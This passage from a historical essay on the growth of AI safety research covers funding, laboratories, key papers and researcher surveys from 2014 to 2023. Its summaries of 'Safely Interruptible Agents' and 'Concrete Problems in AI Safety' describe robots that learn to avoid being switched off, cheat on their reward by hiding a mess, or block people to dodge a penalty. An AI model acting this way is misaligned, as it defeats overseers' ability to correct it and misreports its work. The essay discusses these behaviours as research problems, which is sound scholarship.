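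Researchers of Sutskever's standing could have worked anywhere, and they joined OpenAI even though its co-chairman, Elon Musk, had compared their profession to summoning a demon. Musk's reputation therefore did not put off everyone in the field. But most of them joined to do ordinary AI research. At the end of 2016, a year after its launch, OpenAI probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 people working full time on safety, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Counting the billion dollars promised to OpenAI as money for AI safety would greatly overstate that funding.

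Musk's role in creating OpenAI also fits awkwardly with what he told the governors in 2017 about competition between AI companies, because he had already helped to add a competitor. Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's work on AI, and later sued over its move away from its non-profit origins. A jury rejected his claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

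### Safety research at DeepMind and Berkeley

DeepMind's interest in safety came more from an insider, its co-founder Shane Legg. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and had talked about the risks for years before Google bought the company in 2014. As DeepMind's owner, Google paid for its safety research, which began on a small scale in 2015.

One of its first results was *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute. It describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside to carry boxes in. Suppose the robot earns 5 points for a day indoors and 8 for a full day outdoors. It rains on half the days, and if the robot is outside then, the staff switch it off and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Days outdoors therefore average only 4 points, and the robot learns to stay inside.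 The staff only wanted to keep it dry, but they have taught it to avoid the place where people switch it off.

Orseau and Armstrong proposed making the robot learn as though nobody would interrupt it again. It would then go on valuing a day outdoors at 8 points and would have no reason to avoid the staff. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property, and showed how to modify another method to have it. The problem they studied is a small, mathematical version of the worry about a machine that jams its own off switch.

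AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of them newly arrived. MIRI had seven research fellows. The DeepMind estimate relied on what people in the field said about hiring, and DeepMind did not confirm it. Several recruits at DeepMind and OpenAI came from MIRI, Bostrom's institute or the Future of Life Institute, which Viktoriya Krakovna had co-founded before she joined DeepMind. These recruits were already persuaded that AI risk was serious, so their moves are not evidence that any practitioner had changed their mind. But a leading laboratory was now willing to employ such people openly, which matters for the respectability of their concerns.

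Russell launched Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI at the end of August 2016. Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money, about $5.5 million, with smaller grants from the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. At the launch, Russell said the problem was that machines take the objectives people give them very literally, and he dismissed the evil robots of science fiction. His partners included Selman and the University of Michigan's Michael Wellman, who had both won grants in Musk's programme. Wellman's was to study AI's threats to the financial system, a concern similar to Littman's about trading algorithms.

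### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Google's other deep learning group, Google Brain, had hardly any full-time safety researchers, but in June 2016 it published a paper that did more than any of these teams to put AI safety into ordinary machine learning terms. Amodei had moved there from Baidu, and he wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They divided the subject into five research problems and illustrated each with a cleaning robot:

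- A robot may cause side effects, such as knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- It may cheat on its reward, for example by covering up a mess so that it no longer sees one.
- It cannot ask its owner about every object it finds on the floor, so it has to learn what to throw away from a limited amount of advice.
- It needs to try things out in order to learn, but should not experiment with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
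- What it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Their discussion of side effects retains the third step of Russell's argument, with a vase in place of the hospital. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for each second it takes. The direct route takes 10 seconds and breaks a vase, while a detour around the vase takes 14. The robot gets 90 points for the direct route and 86 for the detour, so it breaks the vase.

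The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but a room also contains lamps, laptops and cats, and nobody can list everything. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising change in general. If the robot loses 20 points for each thing other than the box that ends up different from how it started, the direct route is worth only 70 points and the robot goes round. If the penalty is only 3 points, the direct route still earns 87 and the robot takes it.

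However, a general penalty creates a new problem. Suppose the owner comes in and eats an apple that was on the table. The room has changed, so the robot loses 20 points and finishes with 66. If it spent 5 seconds blocking the owner's way to the apple, it would finish with 81, so a penalty meant to make the robot careful gives it a reason to interfere with people. One remedy in the paper is to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The owner would have eaten the apple anyway, so the robot no longer loses points when that happens, but it now loses 20 points if it blocks the owner.

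The remedy has difficulties too, because the robot has to predict what would have happened without it, and somebody has to decide what counts as a change. But a graduate student in 2016 could test ideas like these in a simulated room, so the paper was probably the best answer yet to Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. A year later, Christiano and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind reported an experiment on learning from limited advice. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices the robot could do a backflip, though nobody had written a reward function for it.

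*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of public discussion about extreme scenarios. Amodei and colleagues said that people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which they thought tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They credited MIRI with studying the safety of very advanced AI, but thought its work more philosophical than theirs and little connected with modern machine learning. They did not mention Musk or Hawking, though Musk's money had paid for some of the work. The acknowledgements recorded that Christiano had support from a Future of Life Institute grant, one of those that Musk's gift had made possible. Steinhardt had won another, for a summer school.

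A researcher could spend a career on any of the five problems while believing that superintelligence is impossible. This made the paper easy for sceptical colleagues to welcome, but it also makes it hard to tell from the research that followed how many people accepted the larger argument.

### Counting a very small field

The best estimates of spending are the ones AI Impacts published in February 2017. Attendance figures in a fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025), the conference formerly called NIPS, give some idea of how fast machine learning grew over the same years.

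| Year | Spending on AI safety | Attendance at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | 2,581 |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 3,852 |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 5,231 |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | 8,008 |
| 2018 | No estimate | 8,648 |

Spending on safety grew about sixfold between 2014 and 2017, if the forecast was right, while attendance tripled. But safety research started from almost nothing, and MIRI and Bostrom's institute did nearly all of it in 2014.

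AI Impacts estimated spending by adding up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, counting only a share of the budget if an organisation also did other work. This method leaves out people who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons, and it fits some of the Future of Life Institute's grants badly, such as one on AI's effects on the economy. For companies, AI Impacts relied on conversations about how much time people spent on safety, and counted each full-time researcher as $300,000. When somebody earning $30,000 a year at a non-profit moved to DeepMind, the estimate therefore rose by $270,000, although the number of researchers stayed the same.

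The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the field depended on Musk. AI Impacts assumed that the winners of the 2015 grants spent 37% of their money in 2016. That would be about $2.5 million, mostly from Musk, and well over a third of all AI safety spending that year.

Head counts are even less certain. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a forum post from 2022, collects several, including Benjamin Todd's recollection of about 30 researchers in 2017 and a figure from the news site Vox of about 50 working full time on technical safety in 2020. An informal list from September 2018 had 37 researchers who concentrated on safety, not including those at MIRI, and another 38 who worked on it part time. By 2025 the field had grown to roughly 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy and other non-technical work, though many of the numbers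 behind that count were guesses based on staff pages and LinkedIn profiles.

The 30 researchers in 2017 equalled about one for every 270 people at NeurIPS. By 2025 there were 600, or one for every 44 of the conference's roughly 26,400 registrants. Attendance is an imperfect measure of the whole field, because it includes students and recruiters and misses everyone who didn't go. Adding up several conferences counts some people more than once. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* gives a total of 27,396 for six large conferences in 2018, after growth averaging 21% a year since 2011.

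Other measures of the boom grew even faster. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) found that papers on neural networks increased by 37% a year between 2014 and 2017, up from 3% a year in the previous four years. Venture capital for American AI start-ups grew 4.5-fold from 2013 to 2017, and the number of advertised jobs that required deep learning grew 35-fold in two years. Safety research was growing quickly, as was nearly everything else in the profession.

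### What hiring can show

Money can attract people who are not persuaded. An academic who needs to pay a student has good reason to describe a project on reliable software as AI safety, and 300 applications is roughly what one would expect when a funder offers millions of dollars for loosely defined research. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were unsure what kinds of research were eligible. Money is a weaker explanation for people who worked on safety full time. Companies were competing for anyone who understood deep learning, so a young researcher who mainly wanted money had easier ways to get it. Those who chose MIRI or a Berkeley doctorate instead probably thought the work mattered.

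The growth of AI safety research is weak evidence of what other machine learning researchers thought. Suppose there were 10,000 machine learning researchers, a figure that could easily be several times too high or too low. If the number working on safety rose from 30 to 75, their share rose from 0.3% to 0.75%, and the other 99.25% could have stayed indifferent. The 2016 survey even suggests that the field could have grown this much without anyone changing their mind. If 8% of the 10,000 gave Russell's problem priority, as in the survey, that is 800 people, over ten times as many as were working on AI safety in any form. Even if people with that view were twice as likely to answer the survey, several hundred of them would still have been doing other work. The reason could be a shortage of posts, worry about what colleagues would think, or a preference for the work they already had.

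Not all the new posts depended on famous outsiders. The 2015 grants would not have existed without Musk, and OpenAI might not have either. The connection is weaker for Berkeley's centre, because its main funder was not one of the celebrities, though that funder had come to know many of the researchers by helping to give away Musk's money. It is weaker still for DeepMind's team, because Legg was worried about superintelligence before Musk discussed it publicly, and his company could afford to fund the research itself.

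## Testimony and comparisons on the effect of famous endorsers

Musk's $10 million can be traced from his announcement to the 37 grants it helped fund, but the evidence on whether Hawking's warning made AI risk easier for others to discuss is mostly testimony. What people said at the time is more reliable than what they remembered later, because people looking back from the 2020s know how fast AI improved. Nearly all the witnesses also wanted AI safety research to grow, so they are most believable when they report something unwelcome.

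### A poor reputation before the famous warnings

Practitioners looked down on the subject before the celebrities took it up. Two months before Hawking's article, Russell discussed it with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was considering AI risk as a cause for donors. According to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he said that some researchers did not regard long-term risk as a serious area of study. For years it had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the field that usually lacked technical credentials. Researchers sometimes took warnings as an attack on AI by people who were afraid of technology. A workshop Russell ran in the late 1990s, "The Big Picture", left him thinking that most of his colleagues were not interested in the long-term effects of their work.

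Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, wrote in 2010 that researchers avoided work on advanced future AI because they would "risk losing our respectability". Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, quotes this in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Practitioners later expressed much the same concern about Musk. He cannot have given the subject its bad name, since Nilsson was writing earlier, but he may have made it worse.

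David Krueger found the same attitude inside a deep learning laboratory. He was already worried about extinction when he joined the University of Montreal in 2013 as a master's student, with Yoshua Bengio as one of his supervisors. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, written more than a decade later, he says he had wondered whether the experts had good reasons not to worry, and found that mostly they had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI arrived, Krueger said it would probably "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

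He first wrote that Russell began speaking out after Bostrom's book, then corrected himself in the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, because Russell had chaired the IJCAI panel in 2013. The order matters for working out who influenced whom, and it is easy to get wrong from memory.

### Acceptance and the reception of Bostrom's book

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy, gave the most detailed account of how endorsements changed someone's mind. He was not a practitioner, but he had spent years trying to find out why practitioners ignored the subject. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, September 2016), he says he used to assume that experts had strong objections to MIRI's arguments but were not bothering to publish them. He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. They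 told him that their colleagues were largely uninterested or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss the risk.

Karnofsky wrote that the biggest change came with the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it. The book got a lot of positive attention, "including from public figures", Russell agreed with its central point, and the critics' arguments seemed weak to Karnofsky. He was very surprised, because he had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying without much success. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it.

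This is about as close as the period comes to a natural experiment on whether the messenger mattered. An Oxford philosopher with famous readers got a hearing for an argument that a small non-profit had failed to get heard. But the messenger was not the only difference. Karnofsky also thought Bostrom had stated the argument more clearly and carefully, and deep learning was taking off at the same time. Karnofsky had also begun to change his mind by June 2014, a month before the book appeared, when he wrote that his best guess was that researchers were neglecting a problem on which action might be useful. The book's reception probably confirmed a suspicion he already had.

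He also describes how a famous endorser could have held the field back. After Musk's gift and the open letter, Karnofsky wondered whether AI risk was still short of money and attention, since whatever had convinced him might have convinced other donors too. He looked into it and decided to give anyway, but a less patient donor could have seen Musk's name and moved on to another cause.

The open letter is harder to interpret. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) notes that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject limited attention before the letter. GiveWell's staff did not know whether the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, but argued that it hardly mattered. If the signatories did, the risk deserved more attention, and if they did not, the people best placed to examine it were apparently not doing so, which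 was also a reason to prepare. This argument leaves out signatories who had thought about loss of control and found it implausible.

Krueger gives a less flattering account of Bostrom's influence. He writes that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation, and that they engaged with the topic only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. He exaggerates, since Russell had engaged with the topic before anyone attacked him. But his account fits Etzioni and Brooks, who both published rebuttals within weeks of Musk's remark about demons. If Krueger is right, the publicity helped by annoying researchers enough to join an argument they would otherwise have avoided.

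Bengio was among those who were irritated. Krueger recalls him saying that people worried because they "read too much science fiction", and pointing out that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. Bengio sent the laboratory's mailing list a radio interview in which he had played down the concerns. A famous book had prompted the argument that followed, but 21 of the 66 replies came from Krueger, who was Bengio's student. Bengio wrote 11. According to Krueger, Bengio fairly quickly came to think that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably work on it, but that there were more pressing problems.

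### Respectability without priority

The email that opened the laboratory's argument, reproduced in *Diary of a Doomer*, shows what Krueger thought at the time. He wrote it after Musk's $10 million gift in January 2015, and told his colleagues that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field" and that public awareness was worth some distortion in the press. He was trying to win over a sceptical laboratory, so he had a strong reason to call the field reputable. But he was now putting in writing, to everyone he worked with, worries he had kept quiet about at the start of his degree.

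By 2016, Krueger remembers, researchers had mostly stopped mocking him. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own work on computer vision. He felt they were humouring him as if he belonged to a cult. He attributes the change to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and to the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference. In the same passage, he mentions Musk for helping to set up OpenAI, not for his warnings.

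Krueger later gave a bleaker account to a Canadian parliamentary committee, testifying that for most of his time in the field the risk of extinction was "a taboo topic" and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. AI safety probably became respectable before talk of extinction did, which would reconcile the two accounts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave people a way to work on safety without bringing up extinction.

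The subject had also gained more attention than commitment. In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning still gave researchers little cultural or institutional incentive to engage with the risks. The Future of Life Institute gave a much more positive account in *The AI Wars* (2015). It wrote that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of 2015, "but that all changed quickly", and credited Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference, two open letters, the celebrities and Musk's money. The institute had organised the conference and distributed the money. Its claim is hard to reconcile with the low priority that researchers gave Russell's problem in the survey the following summer.

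In April 2015, Max Tegmark wrote in *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (Tegmark, 2015) that he and his colleagues were honoured that Gates had called their research programme "absolutely fantastic". By December, when ITIF was calling the whole group Luddites, Russell and Tegmark described the same work as the "growing altruistic focus of AI researchers". Both descriptions were accurate, but Tegmark evidently knew that the second would carry more weight in a dispute about technology.

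### Signs of a backlash

Of those who said publicity had done harm, Karnofsky was the most sympathetic to the warnings. In the same May 2016 article, he wrote with confidence that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had to some degree contributed to inaccurate portrayals in the media. He added that this could lead governments to regulate too early, and that researchers who opposed such regulation could then become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

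Over the previous couple of months, Open Philanthropy had asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers to talk in confidence and had spoken to 25, about three-quarters of them senior. Its staff had made a particular effort to find sceptics but met only a couple of highly sceptical researchers, fewer than they expected. Most of the others had spent little time on the question but seemed generally supportive. A few prominent people who might have been very sceptical declined to take part. Even if all ten researchers who had not yet talked were strong sceptics, they and the two already found would make up only about a third of the 35.

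That is fairly good evidence against a widespread backlash in early 2016, but these researchers were talking to someone with a lot of money to give away. They had nothing to lose by being supportive, and they might have been blunter with a colleague.

Kate Crawford of Microsoft was openly hostile. In a 2016 New York Times article, which Baum quotes, she wrote that warnings by Musk and Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences", and called the hand-wringing a distraction from discrimination by existing systems. Her complaint about the money and conferences is also evidence that the endorsers had been effective. Krueger thinks articles like hers started a rift between people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics, and that it has lasted ever since.

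Baum (2018) credits the book and the celebrities with a "burst of serious consideration" for long-term AI, which then provoked a backlash from people who worked on present-day AI. He cites published articles in support but no measurement of opinion. He also points out a similar split in nanotechnology, which the researcher Cynthia Selin described in 2007. Mainstream scientists there wanted attention and money to go to existing work rather than distant possibilities. Since nanotechnology divided this way without Musk, some of the resistance in AI would probably have appeared without him.

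### Baum on pressure from outside a profession

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguished two ways of getting AI developers to choose designs that are good for society. Extrinsic measures are constraints or incentives imposed from outside, such as regulations. Intrinsic measures make developers want to choose good designs. Most proposals for AI were extrinsic, but Baum argued that intrinsic measures matter at least as much, partly because developers' feelings about an outside rule can decide whether it works.

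His two main examples come from outside computing. Laws that make people clean up after their dogs generally succeed with hardly any enforcement because most owners already agree with them. But some people believe that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would increase flag burning by turning it into a protest against the ban. He recommends intrinsic measures including respected messengers, framing that makes beneficial AI appealing, social norms within the profession, and stigma for AI that is not beneficial.

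By this account, Musk used a poor method when he asked governors for regulation and compared developers to a man summoning a demon. The request was a threat of outside constraint, and the comparison stigmatised the whole profession instead of only its careless members. Russell did better because he made an argument that practitioners could accept without feeling accused. In a statement quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he pointed out that nuclear fusion researchers treat containment as one of the main problems of their field, and he expected control and safety to become central to AI in the same way.

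Baum's idea is useful, but his evidence for it is thin. There had been little research on how to promote beneficial AI, so he borrowed from other subjects, including environmental protection, tax compliance and water conservation. His flag-burning example is only a prediction about an amendment that the United States has never adopted. A Future of Life Institute grant also helped to pay for the paper, although its conclusions did not favour Musk. His theory can explain almost any outcome afterwards, since any measure that fails can be said to have caused a bad reaction. Etzioni did react badly to Musk's call for regulation, but Walsh agreed that governments should start regulating at once.

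None of the surveys tested the effect of an endorser by putting different names on the same warning. Such an experiment would need a lot of researchers. If 70% accepted an argument with Russell's name on it and 60% accepted it with Musk's, the organisers would need about 700 people, split evenly between the two names, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, so an experiment that split them in half could have reliably detected only a gap of about 14 points or more. Experiments on the public would be easier to run, but the results would be a poor guide to how researchers would react, because most members of the public cannot check a claim about utility functions and have no career in AI to protect.

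### The same endorsers and a different danger

In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Hawking and Musk signed it, along with thousands of AI and robotics researchers. By September 2016 it had more than 20,000 signatures, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. As with the January letter, the total includes members of the public.

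The demand for a ban went much further than the January letter, which had asked only for research. Some people in the field opposed a ban, but practitioners who scorned fears of superintelligence did not dismiss concerns about weapons. Etzioni listed weapons among the issues he said Musk was distracting people from, and Walsh wanted regulation to start with them. If practitioners had mainly objected to celebrities speaking about AI, they should have objected to this letter too.

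The comparison is easier to see alongside cases where practitioners gave the warning themselves.

| Who gave the message | What they said | How practitioners responded |
|---|---|---|
| Musk alone, 2014 and 2017 | AI is an existential threat | Many published rebuttals |
| Musk, Hawking and many practitioners, January 2015 | Make AI robust and beneficial | Leading researchers signed, including some sceptics |
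| Musk, Hawking and many practitioners, July 2015 | Ban offensive autonomous weapons | Thousands signed |
| Krueger, a deep learning student, from 2013 | AI may cause human extinction | Colleagues thought he was crazy |
| Russell, in the 2016 survey | Machines may pursue the wrong objective | 70% called the problem at least moderately important |

Musk and Krueger were very different messengers, but both met resistance when they talked about extinction. Musk and Hawking met much less resistance when they endorsed something else. Practitioners therefore seem to have objected more to talk of extinction than to the people raising it.

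But the two letters also had practitioners' names on them, and researchers could sign out of respect for Russell while ignoring Musk. The weapons letter was also easier to sign for other reasons. Russell had told GiveWell in 2014 that building such weapons would require only combining a few existing technologies, and that Human Rights Watch and others already supported a ban. The letter also blamed governments and armies. A warning about superintelligence is harder for a practitioner to sign because it implies that the profession's own long-term goal is dangerous.

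Who gave the warning still made some difference. Krueger recalls that deep learning researchers in his circle wrote off even Russell as a specialist in "good old-fashioned AI", the kind that came before machine learning. If they saw him as a sort of outsider, they were unlikely to listen to a physicist or a carmaker. Advocates have since changed whom they cite. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a later post, recommends asking dismissive people what they know that "the Nobel laureates and the lab heads and the most cited researchers" do not. This argument relies on expertise in the field, which critics said Musk lacked.

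### Other reasons for the growing interest

Progress in deep learning explains much of researchers' growing concern about AI risk, independent of famous endorsers. Russell told GiveWell in February 2014 that the case for putting off work on AI risk had weakened over the previous five to ten years because several parts of the field were advancing so fast. Krueger changed his mind earlier, in late 2012, when he watched Hinton's online course on neural networks. In an afternoon, his estimate of the time until human-level AI fell from at least a century to a couple of decades. He decided to join a deep learning laboratory largely because he was worried about the risk, and believes he was the second person to enter the field for that reason.

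Deep learning also changed Karnofsky's view of the technology in ways that an endorsement from Hawking could not have. He had hoped that people would build AI as a tool that gives answers, not as an agent that pursues goals, and that they could see how it reached its answers. As he learned about reinforcement learning, he came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep networks also seemed extremely hard to inspect.

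Krueger thinks Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, who helped create the deep learning boom, played down the risk partly because their methods had been unfashionable for years and had only recently begun to succeed. He is guessing at their motives, but the researchers with the best view of deep learning's progress were not the first to worry about it.

AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 came too late to explain much of the early interest. The Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and the rush of applications for Musk's money had all happened about a year or more earlier. The victory might have influenced researchers who answered the summer 2016 survey, but Krueger does not mention it when he explains why people became more polite that year, and Karnofsky does not list it among his reasons.

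Advocacy by practitioners probably influenced researchers more than famous endorsers did, especially in making concern about AI risk respectable. Russell was organising discussions before Hawking wrote anything on the subject, and practitioners wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By November 2016, Dafoe and Russell could write, in a reply to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review, that "many prominent AI experts" recognised the possibility of existential risk.

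Of the other explanations, money is the hardest to separate from fame, because Musk supplied both. His gift followed a conference of AI researchers on questions that Bostrom's book had helped make prominent, and it then drew in Open Philanthropy. Each step depended on the ones before it. If a grant needed a worried donor, a willing researcher and a technology that looked powerful, removing any one of them would have stopped it, so the whole grant could be attributed to any of the three.

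Musk and Hawking cannot have caused the IJCAI panel, Legg's doctoral thesis or Krueger's change of career, because all of these came before their warnings. They could have influenced nearly everything that happened from 2015 onwards, but the clearest case is the grants, which Musk funded.

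## Surveys of researchers after 2018

The people who took Musk's grants or joined safety teams were a tiny part of the field. Later surveys can show whether the rest of the field still gave AI risk the same low priority as in 2016.

In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences as the 2016 AI Impacts survey, but changed the wording of some questions. They published the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). AI Impacts asked researchers most of its 2016 questions again in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the three AI Impacts surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

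### The answers since 2016

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | NeurIPS and ICML authors | NeurIPS and ICML authors | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Authors at six venues, including those two |
| Replies (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 524 (17%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% (new definition) | 68% | 70% |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | – | More than in 2016 | 54% |
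| It is harder than other problems in AI | 33% | – | More than in 2016 | 57% |
| It is more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI | 8% | – | More than in 2016, but not the general view | More than in 2016, but not the general view |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 2% (new wording) | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which HLMI has an even chance | 2061 | – | 2060 | 2047 |

A dash means there is no comparable figure. HLMI again means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2016 figure for safety research is 47%, 48% or 49% depending on the paper, but the trend is the same.

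By 2023, a majority of respondents thought Russell had described a very important problem, and a majority thought it was harder than other problems in AI. The first share had risen by 15 points and the second by 24. The second increase weakens one possible excuse for delay, since a hard problem needs an earlier start than an easy one. Yet most researchers still did not think working on the problem was more valuable than other work they could do.

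### One question, asked three times

The question about safety research is the best one for measuring change because AI Impacts kept its wording and definition the same. AI Impacts showed it to a random part of each sample. About 49% of the 167 people who answered in 2016 wanted more priority for safety, compared with 68% of 263 in 2022 and 70% of 1,329 in 2023.

Groups this small can differ by several points through chance. The 19-point rise from 49% to 68% has a standard error of about 4.8 points, the square root of (0.49 × 0.51 / 167) + (0.68 × 0.32 / 263). Its 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 10 to 28 points, so chance is a very poor explanation for the rise. The same calculation for the rise from 68% to 70% gives an interval from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 8, which is consistent with no change.

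Nearly all of the increase had therefore happened by August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the increase that month, with a preliminary figure of 69%. Earlier language models could still have contributed. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of one, GPT-2, because it feared malicious use.

Zhang and colleagues also found 68% in 2019, so the change may have come even earlier. But they had redefined AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, which hardly anyone opposes. They warned that the new definition might explain the difference from 2016. The old wording did not produce a figure that high until 2022.

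Answers to the question also depend on how much safety research already exists. Suppose a researcher thinks that 2% of the field should work on safety. That researcher would answer "more" when the actual share is 0.5% and "less" once it reaches 3%. Safety research grew considerably after 2016, so researchers whose opinions stayed the same should have become less likely to ask for more of it. If respondents were roughly aware of this growth, the 19-point change understates how far opinion moved.

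### New researchers or new opinions?

Support could have risen from 49% to 68% without any researcher changing their mind. AI Impacts invited 1,634 authors in 2016 and, going by the response rate, about 4,300 in 2022. Even if all 1,634 were still publishing at the two conferences, at least 62% of the people invited in 2022 were new to the survey. If support in the older group had stayed at 49%, support of about 80% among the newcomers would have produced the overall 68%.

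Repeated interviews with the same people could separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues recontacted participants from the 2016 survey, but their 68% figure combines those people with new participants. The distinction matters less for the question about the field as a whole, because the field has changed if young researchers take it for granted that safety matters, even if older researchers have kept their views.

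Adding four venues in 2023 probably did not change the results much. Of that year's respondents, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

Differences in who chose to reply are harder to rule out as an explanation for the rise. If 49% of researchers wanted more safety research in both 2016 and 2022, and in 2016 they were as likely to reply as everyone else, then getting 68% in 2022 with a response rate of 17% would have required replies from about 24% of them and only 11% of everyone else. A gap that large seems unlikely because the invitation did not mention risk, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise.

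People who started the survey but didn't finish are a bigger concern for 2022, when only 73% of respondents reached the end. In the worst case, where everyone who left would have opposed more safety research, support would have been 0.73 × 68%, or about 50%, and the rise since 2016 would almost disappear. If they had instead answered as researchers did in 2016, support would have been about 63%, still 14 points higher than in 2016. In 2023, 95% finished, so support would be 66% or 67% even in the worst case. The evidence that support rose between 2016 and 2023 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for exactly when it rose.

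### Sooner, but no more dangerous

Support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, although the expected date of HLMI moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years earlier, but support rose by only 2 points. Many practitioners had said in the earlier debate that the problem could wait because human-level AI was far away. If that was their main reason, support should have risen more when they began to expect HLMI sooner.

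The averages don't show what any individual thought, and HLMI was six years closer by 2022. Still, its distance explains less than the published rebuttals suggested. Researchers may have wanted more safety work because of what existing systems were doing. In 2019, the five issues they rated most important for companies and governments to manage were bias in criminal justice, self-driving cars, failures of critical systems, privacy, and mass surveillance. They rated keeping AI aligned with human values as less important than the American public did.

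The new language models changed researchers' forecasts. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to manage 21 of 32 specific tasks sooner than respondents had in 2022. The combined forecast for when machines could do every occupation had moved from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, and in 2023 it moved back to 2116. The forecasts for tasks and for occupations still contradicted each other, with a gap of about 70 years.

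Researchers came to expect AI sooner, but they did not come to think disaster more likely. The median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance in all three AI Impacts surveys. The mean estimate fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median estimate for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023.

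The apparent fall in alarm after ChatGPT may not be real. In 2022, 559 of the 738 respondents answered this question, and about 268 of them gave at least 10%. If none of the other 179 would have given at least 10%, the share among all respondents was 36%, slightly below the following year's 38%. The safest conclusion is that researchers' estimates of disaster changed little despite the public excitement of 2023.

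The 2019 survey had a median of 2%, lower than the surveys before and after it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers the forecasting half of that survey, reports that 373 people answered the question. The question's wording was similar but not identical to that of the other surveys, so the dip and recovery in the table should not be taken as a change in researchers' opinions.

In the repeated survey questions, support for more safety research grew more than acceptance of Russell's problem. Most researchers came to accept the problem, but most still did not put it ahead of other problems in AI. Many also kept their low opinion of public debate. In 2023, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding, compared with 59% the year before.

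### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Tom Dietterich, who as president of the AAAI had asked his colleagues to keep studying long-term risks, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He would have preferred careful analysis of each risk to a poll about how much people should worry. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

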